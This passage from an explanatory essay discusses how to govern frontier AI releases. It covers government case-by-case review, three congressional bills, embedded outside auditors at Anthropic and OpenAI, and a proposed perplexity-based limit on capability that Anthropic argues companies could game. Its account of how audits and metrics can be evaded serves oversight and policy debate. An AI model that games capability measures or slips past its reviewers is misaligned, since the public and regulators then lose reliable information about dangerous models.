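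Lawfare's October analysis argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. A developer that has watched the government remove a rival's best models has good reason to treat a "voluntary" review as compulsory. Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no published standard that a model must meet.

This approach has advantages. The government acted within days, whereas legislators would have needed months, and it may have had evidence that it couldn't safely publish. An official can also consider a danger that nobody thought of when writing the thresholds.

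But case-by-case decisions create precedents too. After 1 July, the next developer could argue that its model was no more dangerous than the ones the government had just allowed back. If officials had publicly tied the return to a particular safeguard, that argument would work only for models with the same safeguard. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) suggests that outsiders shouldn't expect officials to explain their reasons soon. Without those reasons, a company can cite the precedent for almost any model, and officials can still dismiss it as irrelevant.

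The precedent could also make the government too cautious. If OpenAI's limited release becomes the expected pattern, officials may ask for a limited release even when a model adds little danger. Officials who instead decide each case on its merits face time inconsistency themselves, because a developer that expects them to relent has less reason to prepare.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals from members of Congress would give such decisions a firmer legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules.

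| Proposal | Power over a release | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government can block a dangerous model | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |
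| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Also lets the government block dangerous models |

Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence about Model 6 is unclear, a regulator that can only block releases must decide whether blocking is justified, and the model may go on sale in the meantime. Under Schiff's proposal, the model could not go on sale until the regulator approved it. That protects the public better when tests are weak, but a slow or understaffed regulator could also delay a harmless model.

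Requiring a regulator's approval wouldn't remove precedent from the process, as American medical device regulation shows. A regulator with hundreds of applications may start to clear models because they resemble ones it has already cleared. The SAFE AI Act would address incremental releases more directly by limiting the pace of progress, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for a developer with a new model every ten weeks to release seven.

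### Reviewers inside the companies

Outside reviewers can also strengthen measurement without a new law. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues described a system in which developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used private information. They proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of current practice, reviewers still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, reviewers could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

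Two companies have since given reviewers more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their organisations gain from wider use of the audits they recommend.

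Embedded reviewers could correct a weakness of NASA's reviews, which relied on summaries by the team that wanted to proceed. They can examine the tests directly and ask other staff what a summary left out. They can also follow a model during training, when it may already be dangerous. Because they have the right to publish, they can report that a model has crossed a threshold even if the company disagrees.

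Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators station in banks, but bank examiners have state authority, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. OpenAI's right to request delays could also matter more than it seems. If a new model comes out every ten weeks, a report that appears three months late describes a model customers may already have stopped using.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A reviewer might write, for instance, that the safeguards are adequate for Model 6 as long as it can't use a web browser. If the developer then added a browser or released Model 7, it could no longer cite the old finding. This would prevent a good review from becoming a precedent for models that nobody has reviewed.

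### A limit measured by perplexity

A single developer's threshold can't stop total risk from rising if its rivals carry on. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

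Their suggested metric, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If the *n* words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, if four words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

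Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, not to go below 3.5 on a certain text until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Unlike a set of hacking exercises, perplexity has no maximum score that every good model soon reaches. It is also a single number that doesn't depend on a panel's judgement. The companies would have to use the same text, count words in the same way, and keep the text out of their training data.

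Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the floor could leave its model's text prediction alone and train it by trial and reward to carry out long tasks, which might make the model a much better hacker without lowering its perplexity.

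Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity is the only measure, but weaker if it is one of several. A company could agree to act when either a model's perplexity or its score on a set of dangerous tasks crossed a set threshold. Deciding who judges whether the safeguards are adequate is harder. If each company judges its own, "evolving" limits could move in small steps, each justified by the last. The agreement would be much stronger with an outside judge and a limit that companies couldn't decide on their own to pass.

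### The case against rigid limits

Lawmakers can set a limit in the wrong place, as the EU may have done when it defined the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When the Act passed, that threshold covered a handful of models. By July 2025, the people leading the code's drafting cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. California expects its own definitions to become outdated, so it requires officials to recommend changes every year from 2027.

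A limit can also keep useful models from people who need them. If danger begins at 90, a legal ceiling at 70 blocks Models 7 and 8 unnecessarily. Hospitals and software companies would lose the benefits of those models, and defenders would have weaker tools. If danger begins at 50, the same ceiling is too high, and a company can describe a dangerous Model 6 as within the legal limit.

Limits that bind only some developers may favour the less careful ones. The state laws' framework rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. A strict rule in one country can also send customers to developers elsewhere. These problems are a good reason to seek limits that cover all the leading companies, but a weaker reason to have none, since every developer could use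 the same argument to avoid limits.

These objections count much more against writing a score into law than against setting a procedure for how a developer changes its own threshold. Lawmakers could let the developer choose the threshold but require it to list each change and give 30 days' notice before loosening a rule. A developer that had set its threshold too low could then correct it within a month.
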